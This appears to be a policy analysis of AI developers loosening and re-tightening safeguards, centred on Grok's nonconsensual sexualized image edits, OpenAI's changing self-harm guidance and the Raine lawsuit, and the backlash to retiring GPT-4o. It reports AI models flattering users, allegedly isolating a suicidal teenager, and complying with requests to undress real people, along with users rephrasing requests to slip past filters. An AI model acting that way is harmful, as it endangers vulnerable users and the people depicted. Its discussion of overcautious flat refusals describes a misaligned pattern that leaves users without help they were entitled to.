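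X first restricted Grok's image creation on January 8, limiting it to people who paid for certain services. The Independent gives the date as January 9, possibly because of the time difference between California and London. X added stricter limits the following week. By the lower estimate, Grok had been posting an average of 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, so acting even one day earlier would have prevented a great deal of harm.

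### Months: OpenAI's guidance on self-harm

OpenAI changed its guidance on self-harm at least twice before Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued the company that August. In October, they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards to increase engagement. *News Alert* (2025) summarizes the case from the family's side.

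According to the family, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told the model to refuse to discuss self-harm and suggested the reply "I can't answer that." On May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched, new guidelines told it not to "change or quit the conversation" and not to encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI revised the guidance again on February 12, 2025, in the Model Spec revision it presented as an embrace of intellectual freedom. The family says this revision removed suicide prevention from the list of fully disallowed content and told the model to "take care in risky situations" and try to prevent imminent harm.

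The wording of the guidelines is public, but OpenAI's motive for changing them is much harder to establish. The family alleges that OpenAI wanted more engagement and that it shortened GPT-4o's safety testing to launch ahead of Google. The changes to the guidelines alone can't show that either allegation is true.

OpenAI denies the allegations. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company argued that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said the model had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of serious risk for years before he used it.

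#### The case for staying in the conversation

OpenAI could have had a good reason to stop refusing. Crisis organizations generally advise people to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, listen, and help the person reach support. A model that answers "I can't answer that" does none of this, and the person may decide not to mention such thoughts again. By this reasoning, the 2022 rule produced many mistaken refusals, and some could have been dangerous.

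OpenAI later took the same general approach with more expert help. For an update on October 3, 2025, the company worked with over 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognize distress, respond with care and guide people toward real-world support, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). It reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. This is OpenAI's own measure of the model's answers, and it doesn't show what happened to users. Still, it suggests that there had been a lot to improve, and that a developer can make these conversations considerably safer without going back to outright refusal.

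Advice for human helpers applies only partly to a chat model. A counselor who stays in a conversation can also judge whether the danger is increasing and involve someone else, so a model that only keeps talking follows half of the advice. The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT isolated their son and made his situation worse, which would be wrong whether the model was supposed to refuse or keep talking. The most important questions about the change are therefore how the model behaved once it stopped refusing and whether OpenAI had tested that behavior well enough.

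#### What one user's record can show

*News Alert* gives these figures for the teenager's use of ChatGPT:

| Month in 2025 | Chats per day | Share with self-harm language |
|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% |
| March | 200 | 11% |
| April | 300 | 17% |

Chats with self-harm language increased even more steeply than their share of all chats, because the total number of chats also rose. The figures imply about 22 such chats a day in March and about 51 in April, up from roughly one a day or fewer in January. The family attributes the increase to OpenAI's February change.

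That may be right, but the record can't show it. A person whose crisis is deepening is likely to talk about it more, whatever rules the model follows. The conversations could have worsened the crisis, reflected it, or both. The record also includes only one month of figures from before the change, and no comparison with similar users whose model stayed the same.

It isn't clear whether the February text had reached the model before the teenager died, since he died 58 days after the revision and OpenAI's specification can be about three months ahead of its models. The company could just as well have trained the model on the new approach before publishing it. OpenAI's internal records could settle this, and the lawsuit may make them public. The April 25 update that made GPT-4o flatter users can't have contributed, because it came two weeks after his death.

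*News Alert* cites an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before ending their lives. The estimate doesn't measure how many of those deaths the model caused. ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide after such conversations even if the model had no effect on anyone or helped people on average.

OpenAI could still be at fault, because a transcript can show that a model gave dangerous replies, and a developer can be at fault for those even if no one can prove what they led to. But to estimate how much harm the change in guidance caused, researchers would need to compare many users before and after it. The best evidence would come from OpenAI's records of an update that reached some people earlier than others.

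#### How long the public waited

If the family is right that the changes in guidance caused the death, the harm came 11 months after the first change and two months after the second. The parents sued four and a half months after the death. The same day, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family's claim about the two changes became public only in October 2025, more than 17 months after the first change.

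A verdict could take much longer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge combined the early stages of 13 lawsuits, including the Raine case. By July 2026 there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In August, the judge was still approving the team of lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The growing number of cases shows that more families blame ChatGPT, but not how often they are right, because publicity about one lawsuit encourages others.

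### Tests of newer models with teenagers

Developers can look for this kind of harm before release, and OpenAI now tests its models on difficult conversations with users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in six areas: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra did better in all six and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

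The card also reports that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. Astra therefore shows that a model can refuse less without becoming less safe for teenagers. These results apply only to Astra. OpenAI published a separate card for an update to two related models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on October 7.

OpenAI cautions that its tests concentrate on difficult and unusual cases, so the scores don't show how often a model fails in everyday use. A model can also score better than the previous one and still not be good enough. In August 2026, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections. Users are placed in it automatically if OpenAI estimates that they are under 18 or they give an age from 13 to 17, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Seven weeks later, the child safety group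 Common Sense Media called the product an unacceptable risk and said it had failed in five key areas, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

These findings are compatible because OpenAI measured whether a new model was better than an old one, while Common Sense Media judged whether a product met its standard. Neither measured how many teenagers were harmed, and that harm could take far longer than seven weeks to appear.

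### What sets the delay

#### Whether the output is public

The Grok image case allows a fairly direct comparison between public and private output. Grok posted images publicly through its X account, but people could also make them privately through its app and website. X restricted the public account after ten days and tightened those limits a week later. When Conger and colleagues published their article on January 22, the app and website still let users make sexual content. AI Forensics found that the app and website produced far more explicit images than the X account, including full nudity. On January 19, the group was still finding images that appeared to show minors.

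This fits the idea that companies act sooner when everyone can see the output. Journalists could count millions of public images using data from a company that collects X posts, but no such count exists for the private ones. However, visibility is only one possible reason xAI acted sooner on public images. It may also have considered private images less harmful, or had commercial reasons to keep allowing them.

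The first public report of harm can take much longer when harms are less visible, even if the amount of harm is the same. Suppose a loosened model causes an average of ten serious harms a month, at random times, and each is equally likely to become public. If every case becomes public immediately, the average wait for the first report is about three days. If only 2% ever do, the average wait is five months. These numbers are invented, but they show why a first month without reports is much weaker evidence of safety for a private chat model than for one that posts on a social network.

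#### Whether one exchange is enough

A sexualized image can harm its subject as soon as Grok posts it, even if the user doesn't trust the model or talk to it for long. Emotional reliance develops over repeated conversations, and a model's worst effect may come after hundreds of replies that each look fairly harmless. The Astra card similarly says that the danger of violence or self-harm is often clear only from the whole conversation.

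Slow harms are also harder to test for. A developer can check thousands of image requests in an afternoon but can't easily reproduce a relationship that developed over several months. OpenAI has tried to address part of this problem with a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. Astra performed better than its predecessor in tests of difficult conversations of this kind, though the tests don't show what happened to users.

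A forecast should therefore allow for two different delays after the same loosening. For example, if a developer permits romantic role-play, people may share embarrassing or offensive replies within hours, but any increase in loneliness or dependence would take months to appear.

#### Who is watching, and what they do

In the Grok and GPT-4o cases, users could see at least some of the problem. When a person in crisis talks to a model in private, the developer is usually the only other party who could notice. According to Bloomberg Government, the Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it for requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm. *News Alert* adds that OpenAI's systems had internally flagged users' chats about self-harm and suicide. If these allegations are true, much of the delay occurred because OpenAI didn't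 act on warnings it already had.

Developers can also misread favorable metrics, as OpenAI did with the early ratings of its flattering update. On January 6, during the Grok image crisis, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images. Engagement and user ratings can rise because of the behavior that is causing harm. A developer that relies on them alone may respond later than one that also checks samples of conversations and listens to people who aren't its users, such as the women in the images.

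#### Why known delays are probably too short

The recorded cases are biased toward short delays because some slower harms haven't emerged yet. OpenAI's rewritten Model Spec was five weeks old in early December 2026. If it causes a harm that takes as long to become public as the one alleged in the Raine case, the public won't hear about it until 2027 or 2028. Slow harms are also harder to connect to a particular change, because the developer will have updated the model many times before they emerge.

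This bias also affects changes that turned out well. People may notice within minutes that a model has stopped refusing a harmless question, but benefits such as a user seeking help after a supportive conversation can take months to appear. To compare the two fairly, a developer would need to decide before the change which outcomes to count, then follow the same users long enough to observe both.

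## What it costs to tighten again

A developer that loosens a model may face fines, lawsuits or bans even if it reverses the change the next day. To reverse it, engineers have to build and test a restriction, and harm continues until the restriction works. A hasty restriction blocks harmless requests, and people who liked the looser model get angry. How serious these problems are depends largely on which part of the system the developer loosened.

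### Reversal times by part

Editing a system prompt takes hours, but it may not fully correct the model's behavior. OpenAI's prompt edit in April 2025 reduced GPT-4o's flattery without ending it, so the company also restored the previous model. The rollback took about a day, which OpenAI attributed to keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults.

Restoring an old model also discards any other improvements made since, so the loss grows with time. To undo a year-old loosening this way, a developer would give up a year of other improvements, and it would need to have kept the old model in working order.

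New filters take longer to introduce. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report under the country's privacy law, gives a timeline of the companies' response to misuse of Grok's image editing. X and xAI learned on December 28, 2025, that people were using Grok to sexualize photographs. They introduced their first technical limits 11 days later, on January 8, and extended them on January 14. In the meantime, they searched for and removed rule-breaking images, but that did not stop Grok from making more.

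OpenAI's response to complaints about GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how long retraining takes, although the complaints concerned tone rather than refusals. In August 2025, some users told the company they missed GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI (2026) wrote that this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out in December (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026), about four months after the complaints. OpenAI would have trained new models anyway, so an urgent fix might take less time.

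A developer can't recall open weights. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original altered models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed, repackaged copies of such models. There were about 2.4 copies for every original, so taking down an original usually leaves copies available. These counts of pages on the site don't measure how many people use the models or what for. They do suggest that people who want a less restricted open model can already find one, which limits both the harm a developer adds by loosening its next release and the good it does by tightening the one after.

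| Part loosened | Example | Time to reverse | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | GPT-4o's flattery | Hours | Part of the problem |
| Model version | GPT-4o's flattery | About a day | The update's other improvements were gone |
| Filters | Grok's image editing | 11 days to the first limits, 17 to the wider ones | Gaps that testers were still finding months later |
| Training | GPT-5's tone | About four months | Some users still preferred GPT-4o |
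| Open weights | Altered models on Hugging Face | No recall possible | Every existing copy |

### Grok after January 8, 2026

Outsiders tested Grok repeatedly after xAI tightened it, so there is unusually good evidence of what the restrictions did. The companies told the Canadian commissioner that X's "Edit Image" button launched on December 23–24, several days earlier than The Independent had reported. If so, the first limits came about 15 days after the launch instead of ten.

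On January 8, xAI limited the public account's image creation to paying users. These users are easier to identify in theory, but a deepfakes expert told Fortune (2026) that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. The companies say that they also blocked the account that day from producing sexualized images of identifiable people.

The companies told the commissioner that on January 14 they applied the same block to Grok's private versions for all users. X's public statement that day was narrower. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that the statement barred the public account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. X promised to block such images in its private chatbot only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

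#### The public account

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images that Grok's public account produced around the end of December. By January 13–14, AI Forensics put the share below 10%. The total number of images also fell after January 8, so the number showing people in minimal attire must have dropped by more than 80%.

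Most of that drop came before the January 14 limits could have had much effect. The block on sexualized requests is probably a better explanation than the paywall alone, because a paywall reduces the number of images without necessarily changing what they show. But the craze may also have been fading by then, and people willing to pay may have wanted different pictures.

X claimed a smaller effect than AI Forensics measured. In March, it told the commissioner that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that X had not given the original total. The results may differ because X counted a narrower category of image or started from a period when some limits already applied.

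Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often Grok still made sexualized images of real people. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and used a model to flag cases in which a user asked for such an image and Grok made one. A member of the research team then checked all 2,643 flagged cases and confirmed 1,526. That is 3.05% of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyze, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

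This 3% can't be compared with the fall from 53% to under 10%, because AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, including people nobody had asked Grok to undress. Cases still appeared throughout the five weeks. They usually made up a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations, with a peak slightly above 6%.

The remaining requests may reflect how X had defined its limits. Conger and colleagues found in January that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In Fontana and colleagues' later sample, only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved replacing clothes with swimwear, while 54.1% involved another or broader change to a sexualized outfit, such as a bunny suit. Users may have switched to requests the filter didn't block. But nobody sorted the December images into the same categories, so swimwear may never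 have made up as large a share of requests as the news coverage implied.

Many of the requests were also small edits that look innocent on their own, such as undoing a button or changing a pose. A filter that checks one message at a time will miss some of these, and one strict enough to catch them all would block a lot of ordinary photo editing.

A few users made a large share of the remaining requests. In the sample, 839 people made the 1,526 confirmed requests, and nine of them made about a fifth, or roughly 34 each. Suspending those nine would have taken far less work than improving the filter, though they could have opened new accounts. If the paywall was still in force, they were paying customers whose details X held, which supports the doubts about how much a paywall deters.

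#### The private versions

The chatbot, app and website changed much less. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to make the images sexual or humiliating, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on January 14–16 and 29 of 43 on January 27–28. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or near-identical request, so stricter limits were possible.

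Desmarais (2026) reports another mid-January analysis, in which an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content examined showed nudity or sexual activity. That alone doesn't show that a filter failed, because xAI permits some adult content and an invented character can't be a victim. The Reuters test is more informative because the reporters knew whose photographs they had uploaded and what they had told Grok about consent.

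Some limits seem to have protected women better than men. A reporter for The Verge found that Grok readily removed his clothes in pictures on the app, on the website and in the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. There is no sign that abuse on the public account shifted toward men. About 81% of the people in minimal attire in AI Forensics' December sample appeared to be women, and Fontana and colleagues found almost the same proportion among the people targeted in February and March.

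By June 2026 the private versions had apparently improved. A *WIRED* review, described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, still found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of real women on Grok's website. But researchers told *WIRED* that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the number of images that undress real people. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were also complaining about tighter moderation, which is weak but independent evidence that the filters had some effect.

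#### What the tightening cost

The tighter limits also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Free users lost image generation through the public account in January, and xAI later banned them from making images and videos in one section of its app and limited how much they could make in another. Almost 97% of the image conversations that Fontana and colleagues analyzed involved no confirmed abuse, so most people blocked by a blanket limit probably wanted something harmless. The tests of Grok checked for harmful images that got through, but none measured how many harmless edits it had started to refuse.

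Filters also need continuing work. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it was developing a system that better accounts for the context of a request. According to Global News, the companies promised quarterly reports and independent audits until they fully resolve the problem. They will have to build some of the measurements first, because xAI told the commissioner it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made with its own app and website. The commissioner argued that stronger safeguards before the launch would have cost about the same as the design the companies chose and still have let people edit images.

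### Taking away a model people rely on

Even if a developer can have the old model ready within a day, users may not accept the change. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. This was mainly a product upgrade, though the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Some users felt they had lost behavior they valued, as also happens when a developer makes a warm or permissive model more restrained.

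Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI changed course within 24 hours after requests from paying customers and brought GPT-4o back as an option.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some of the people who used it for work had spent months learning the model's quirks and building routines around them, and even a more capable model could break those routines. Posts objecting to the loss of choice tended to present the protest as a matter of users' rights. This suggests that forcing the switch made the reaction worse, although a study of posts can't prove it.

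The share of users who felt attached is uncertain. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) classified 150 posts and found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. That study and Lai's both covered only people upset or interested enough to post, and Lai's 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts.

OpenAI's change in September was closer to a deliberate tightening. The company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that 7.9% of those clear enough to classify were mainly about this kind of intervention. People complained that the model had become more rigid or less capable, and it is hard for users to tell this kind of safety measure from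 a fault.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 190 days after its first attempt. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The share was higher among people who had the choice, because only paying subscribers could select older models.

The notice didn't prevent a protest. Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement, above its August level. By then the movement had had six months to organize, so this doesn't show that notice is useless. OpenAI still went through with the retirement, perhaps because newer models had taken over nearly all usage. Waiting made the change easier for the company, but the people still using GPT-4o at the end may have minded most.

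Some users tried to keep GPT-4o by other means, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* a few days before the retirement. OpenAI had left the model available to software developers, so a determined user could still reach a version of it. But only 2.3% of the posts Wu classified were mainly about alternatives. In more than a quarter of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, users wrote that nothing else was an adequate substitute.

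Users who moved to a replacement could soon lose that too. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1, one of the two models OpenAI had shaped in response to the complaints, was removed from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

#### Replika in 2023

An earlier case involved Replika, an app that offers AI companions. About half of its users were in romantic relationships with their companions. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika added stronger age checks but also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide. Companions that had responded to sexual messages now replied "let's change the subject."

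*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the update. It found more signs of mourning and worse mental health afterwards. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In a separate survey of 101 active users recruited on Reddit, respondents said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

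The comparison of posts can't show how the average user fared. Distressed people had more reason to post after the update, and the publicity may have drawn in others. The researchers also ran controlled experiments to test whether such changes cause distress, but participants read about a companion changing, which is much milder than losing one's own.

Replika partly gave in on March 24, seven weeks after the Italian order, and let people who had joined before February 1 switch back to the earlier version. *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* quotes its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, on the "common thread" in the stories users had sent in. New users, who had never had the feature and so had no relationship to lose, stayed under the stricter rule.

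Letting existing users keep the old behavior reduces the distress, but it may exempt the people the change was meant to help. If a developer tightens a model because some users depend on it too heavily, those users are likely to be the most upset by the change and the quickest to accept an exemption. Tightening does real harm by distressing them, but their distress may also be evidence that the looser model was causing their dependence.

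### Platforms that tightened again

X and Meta have both tightened some enforcement since relaxing their rules. Meta did so for violent content in 2025. X told the Canadian commissioner that it had issued stricter internal guidelines on January 16 and 22, 2026, and retrained its safety team to deal with unwanted sexual content. These changes addressed particular problems and didn't restore the protections against hateful conduct that both companies had removed from their rules.

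A platform can put a sentence back in its rules in minutes, but it may no longer have the people who used to enforce it. X lost many moderators after Musk bought it, which might explain why 11 days passed between its crisis protocol and the first technical limits on Grok. The companies may also have been reluctant to restrict a feature that was attracting record traffic, and their account doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

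Automated tools should be easier to restore than staff, as long as someone has maintained them. Meta could resume scanning for milder violations, but people invent new insults and code words, so a filter left idle for a year or two would probably catch less than before. Keeping the filter running to record violations without removing them would avoid much of this loss and also show how much harm the looser rule allowed.

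Users' reports are a poor substitute for either. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported nonconsensual sexual images on X. Reports under the platform's rules on such images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly. X could evidently remove images quickly, so its failure to act on the other reports wasn't technical.

Limited access to data makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a tightening has worked. Fontana and colleagues had to set up ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies, because X requires a login and might have blocked a single account that made so many requests. Collecting data can also lead to a lawsuit, as it did in 2023, when Musk sued CCDH over data it had collected from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Conger and colleagues.

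## How users, the public and governments respond

People complain about a platform or model with loosened safeguards far more often than they stop using it. Advertisers did leave X, though they had several reasons to. Governments reacted to Grok's sexualized images within days, but the two biggest European investigations were still open months later.

### Users

#### Leaving X

After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many users opened accounts on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) tracked 136,009 of them and found that they used the two services in parallel. A larger wave came in November 2024, when Bluesky, a close imitation of the old Twitter, grew from about 13 million accounts to more than 20 million in a month. This was just after a US presidential election in which Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump. Many of those people probably left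 because of Musk's politics, and it is hard to say how many left because of hateful posts.

People can also open an account elsewhere without leaving X. X's own reports under EU law show that its monthly users in the EU fell by about a tenth between 2024 and early 2025, which is a real loss, though most users stayed.

Loosening a model's safety behaviors should drive away few users unless it also changes the answers they get to ordinary questions, as GPT-4o's flattery did. Chat users who dislike a change can switch to a competitor in minutes, whereas people stay on a social network partly because everyone else is there. But chat users have less reason to leave, because someone who objects to a model writing erotica can choose not to ask for any, while someone who objects to hateful posts on X may see them anyway.

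#### Grok's audience

There is no sign that Grok lost many users because of its scandals. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, a few months after Grok's antisemitic posts. A single estimate can't show whether the number would have been higher without the posts.

In the Grok image scandal, users used the new feature, and X announced record engagement. Many of the people who objected were women whose photographs Grok had altered, and they could not stop the abuse by closing an account.

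#### What Meta's users said

UltraViolet and two other campaign groups surveyed about 7,000 users of Meta's platforms after the company relaxed its rules in January 2025. Of these, 66% said they had seen harmful content and 77% said they felt less safe speaking freely.

These percentages can't be applied to Meta's users as a whole. The respondents were not a random sample, and a survey by groups that campaign against online hate probably attracts people who have already experienced it. There is also no earlier figure to compare the 66% with. Many people had seen harmful content on Facebook before 2025, so the same survey a year earlier might have produced a similar result. The 77% is more informative because that question was about a change, although people who had read about the new rules might have reported feeling less safe without having seen anything different.

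Meta's users did not leave in noticeable numbers. By the company's count, the number of people using at least one of its apps each day rose from 3.35 billion in December 2024 to 3.54 billion in September 2025. This doesn't contradict the survey, because a gay user who feels less safe may stop posting about a partner but still read Facebook every day and be counted as a daily user. Meta could look for this effect by comparing how often people in the groups that lost protection posted before and after the change.

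#### Demand for looser models

Many users want models to refuse less, and some have a good case. In a post on X on October 14, 2025, Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He wrote that OpenAI would now "treat adult users like adults".

A common complaint is that rules written to protect teenagers also apply to everyone else. Estimating users' ages solves only part of this problem, because OpenAI's system still restricts adults it mistakes for teenagers. The company can reduce these errors by requiring more certainty before it classifies someone as a teenager, but then it will treat more teenagers as adults.

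Some of the annoyance comes from how a model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Answers that gave general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The person's reason for asking made almost no difference. The participants were only rating responses, so someone who needed the missing details might have been less forgiving. Still, a developer could prevent many complaints by changing how a model refuses, without allowing anything likely to do harm.

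People's behavior is consistent with their stated views. Kireyev found that refusals made users of several models less likely to continue a conversation, and people have shared thousands of open-weight models altered to refuse less. But demand isn't evidence that a request is harmless, since there is also demand for tools that undress people in photographs.

### The public

Survey experiments are a better guide than petitions to what the wider public wants, because they include people who have never complained. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) showed 2,564 Americans descriptions of social media posts that denied the Holocaust, climate change or an election result, or that opposed vaccination. The researchers varied who had posted, how many followers they had, whether they had posted such content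 before and how much harm had resulted. Participants decided whether to remove the post and whether to penalize the account.

Most chose to remove the posts, though they were more reluctant to suspend the accounts. They were more willing to do either if the harm was severe or the person was a repeat offender. Who the person was made little or no difference. In all four cases, Republicans were less willing to act than Democrats or independents.

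In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) found much less support for removing posts. They ran two experiments, with 5,130 and 3,734 participants, on posts that were rude, intolerant or threatening. People wanted more done about worse posts, and their views also depended on whom the post targeted, but overall demand for moderation was limited.

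The two results are compatible. Kozyreva and colleagues told participants what harm the misinformation had caused, while people reading an insulting post have to guess whether it caused any. If this explains the difference, public support for a restriction depends heavily on whether people can picture the harm. A developer that loosens a rule might face little opposition at first but a great deal after one vivid case, even if harm has not become more common.

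Neither experiment covered chat models, and the results might not apply to them. Removing a post keeps its author from reaching other people, whereas a model that refuses a request withholds help from the person asking. A person who wants Facebook to remove Holocaust denial may also want a chat model to explain the deniers' arguments to a student who has to rebut them. The partisan gap might carry over more easily, since politicians have accused chat models of the same bias as platforms.

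Polls that find people worried about AI don't fill this gap, because someone can want AI development to slow down and still resent a model that refuses an ordinary request. An experiment that copied the design of Kozyreva and colleagues would be more useful. It would show people requests to a chat model and vary who is asking, why, and what could go wrong.

### Advertisers

Advertisers pulled back from X much more than its users did. Twitter took in $4.4 billion in 2022, about 90% of it from advertising, and X's ad sales in 2025 were $1.8 billion, according to Social Media Today. Ad sales therefore fell by about 55%, which slightly understates the drop under Musk because he already owned the company for the last two months of 2022.

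X now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, whose financial filings give more recent figures. According to a filing quoted in Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy*, advertising revenue grew by $116 million in 2025. *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (Kirkland, 2026) gives quarterly figures.

| Period | Advertising revenue | Compared with |
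|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2022, Twitter's last before the sale | $1.08 billion | |
| Second quarter 2025 | about $450 million (implied) | down 58% on 2022 |
| First quarter 2026 | $343 million | |
| Second quarter 2026 | $367 million | down 18% on 2025, 66% on 2022 |

The recovery in X's advertising in 2025 was small, and it seems to have reversed in 2026. The drop followed the scandal over Grok's images, which might have put some advertisers off, though no one has shown that it did. SpaceX's finance chief said only that an overhauled ad system was responsible for the slight improvement in X's advertising in the second quarter.

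Looser moderation explains only part of the longer decline. MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026) mentions that X abandoned most of its efforts to keep advertisements away from offensive posts, which is a consequence of loosening. It also lists things Musk did to advertisers that were not, such as insulting them from a stage at a *New York Times* event and suing some of the largest, along with their trade association.

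Meta, by comparison, relaxed similar rules without attacking its customers, and its revenue grew by about a fifth in 2025. Companies that sell online may feel they can't do without Facebook and Instagram, whereas X was always easier to drop. X's losses are therefore best treated as an extreme case, not the usual result of relaxing a rule.

The effect should be even weaker for a chat model. Most developers earn their money from subscriptions and from businesses that build on their models, rather than from ads beside private answers. Business customers could also leave if they feared that a looser model would embarrass them, but many of them can set their own restrictions in the system prompt, which advertisers on X could not do. Musk can also afford to lose advertisers, because X's ads brought in about a sixth of the $2.2 billion that SpaceX's AI division made in the second quarter of 2026.

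### Governments and Grok's images

#### The first month

Governments responded to Grok's images faster than to any other loosening of a chat model described so far. In early January 2026, while X was still introducing its first limits, India's government sent the company a formal notice. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, the government accused X of neglecting its due diligence and told it to curb explicit AI images. French prosecutors began a criminal case in response to complaints about deepfakes, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether.

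| Government or agency | First formal step | What had come of it |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | January 10, 2026: blocked Grok | Conditionally restored access on February 1 |
| Malaysia | January 11: blocked Grok | Restored access on January 23 |
| United Kingdom (Ofcom) | January 12: opened an investigation | No finding or fine by October 14 |
| California | January 14: opened an investigation | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16 |
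| European Commission | January 26: opened an investigation | No outcome by December 3 |

This pressure may have influenced how X tightened Grok. The company announced wider limits on January 14, after the two blocks and the start of the British investigation. It also promised to stop its private chatbot from undressing people, but only in places where that is illegal, which suggests that the law was at least part of the reason. But X had faced a week of bad publicity, and it set its first limits on January 8, before any of the steps in the table.

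The blocks were the quickest response and the bluntest, because they also stopped people from using Grok for harmless things. They ended within weeks. Blocking a whole service gives a government leverage over the company, but the block is hard to sustain once the company offers a plausible fix.

#### Britain

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect people from illegal content. Elon Musk said the government wanted "any excuse for censorship", in reply to a post asking why no one was looking at other AI platforms. One reason is that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined when Reuters reporters asked them to make the kind of images Grok had made. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* also quotes Daisy Dixon, one of the women users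 had digitally undressed with Grok, who said that calling it censorship "just deflects from the issue at hand".

Three days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images. Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but continued to investigate what had already happened. Britain's data protection regulator also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

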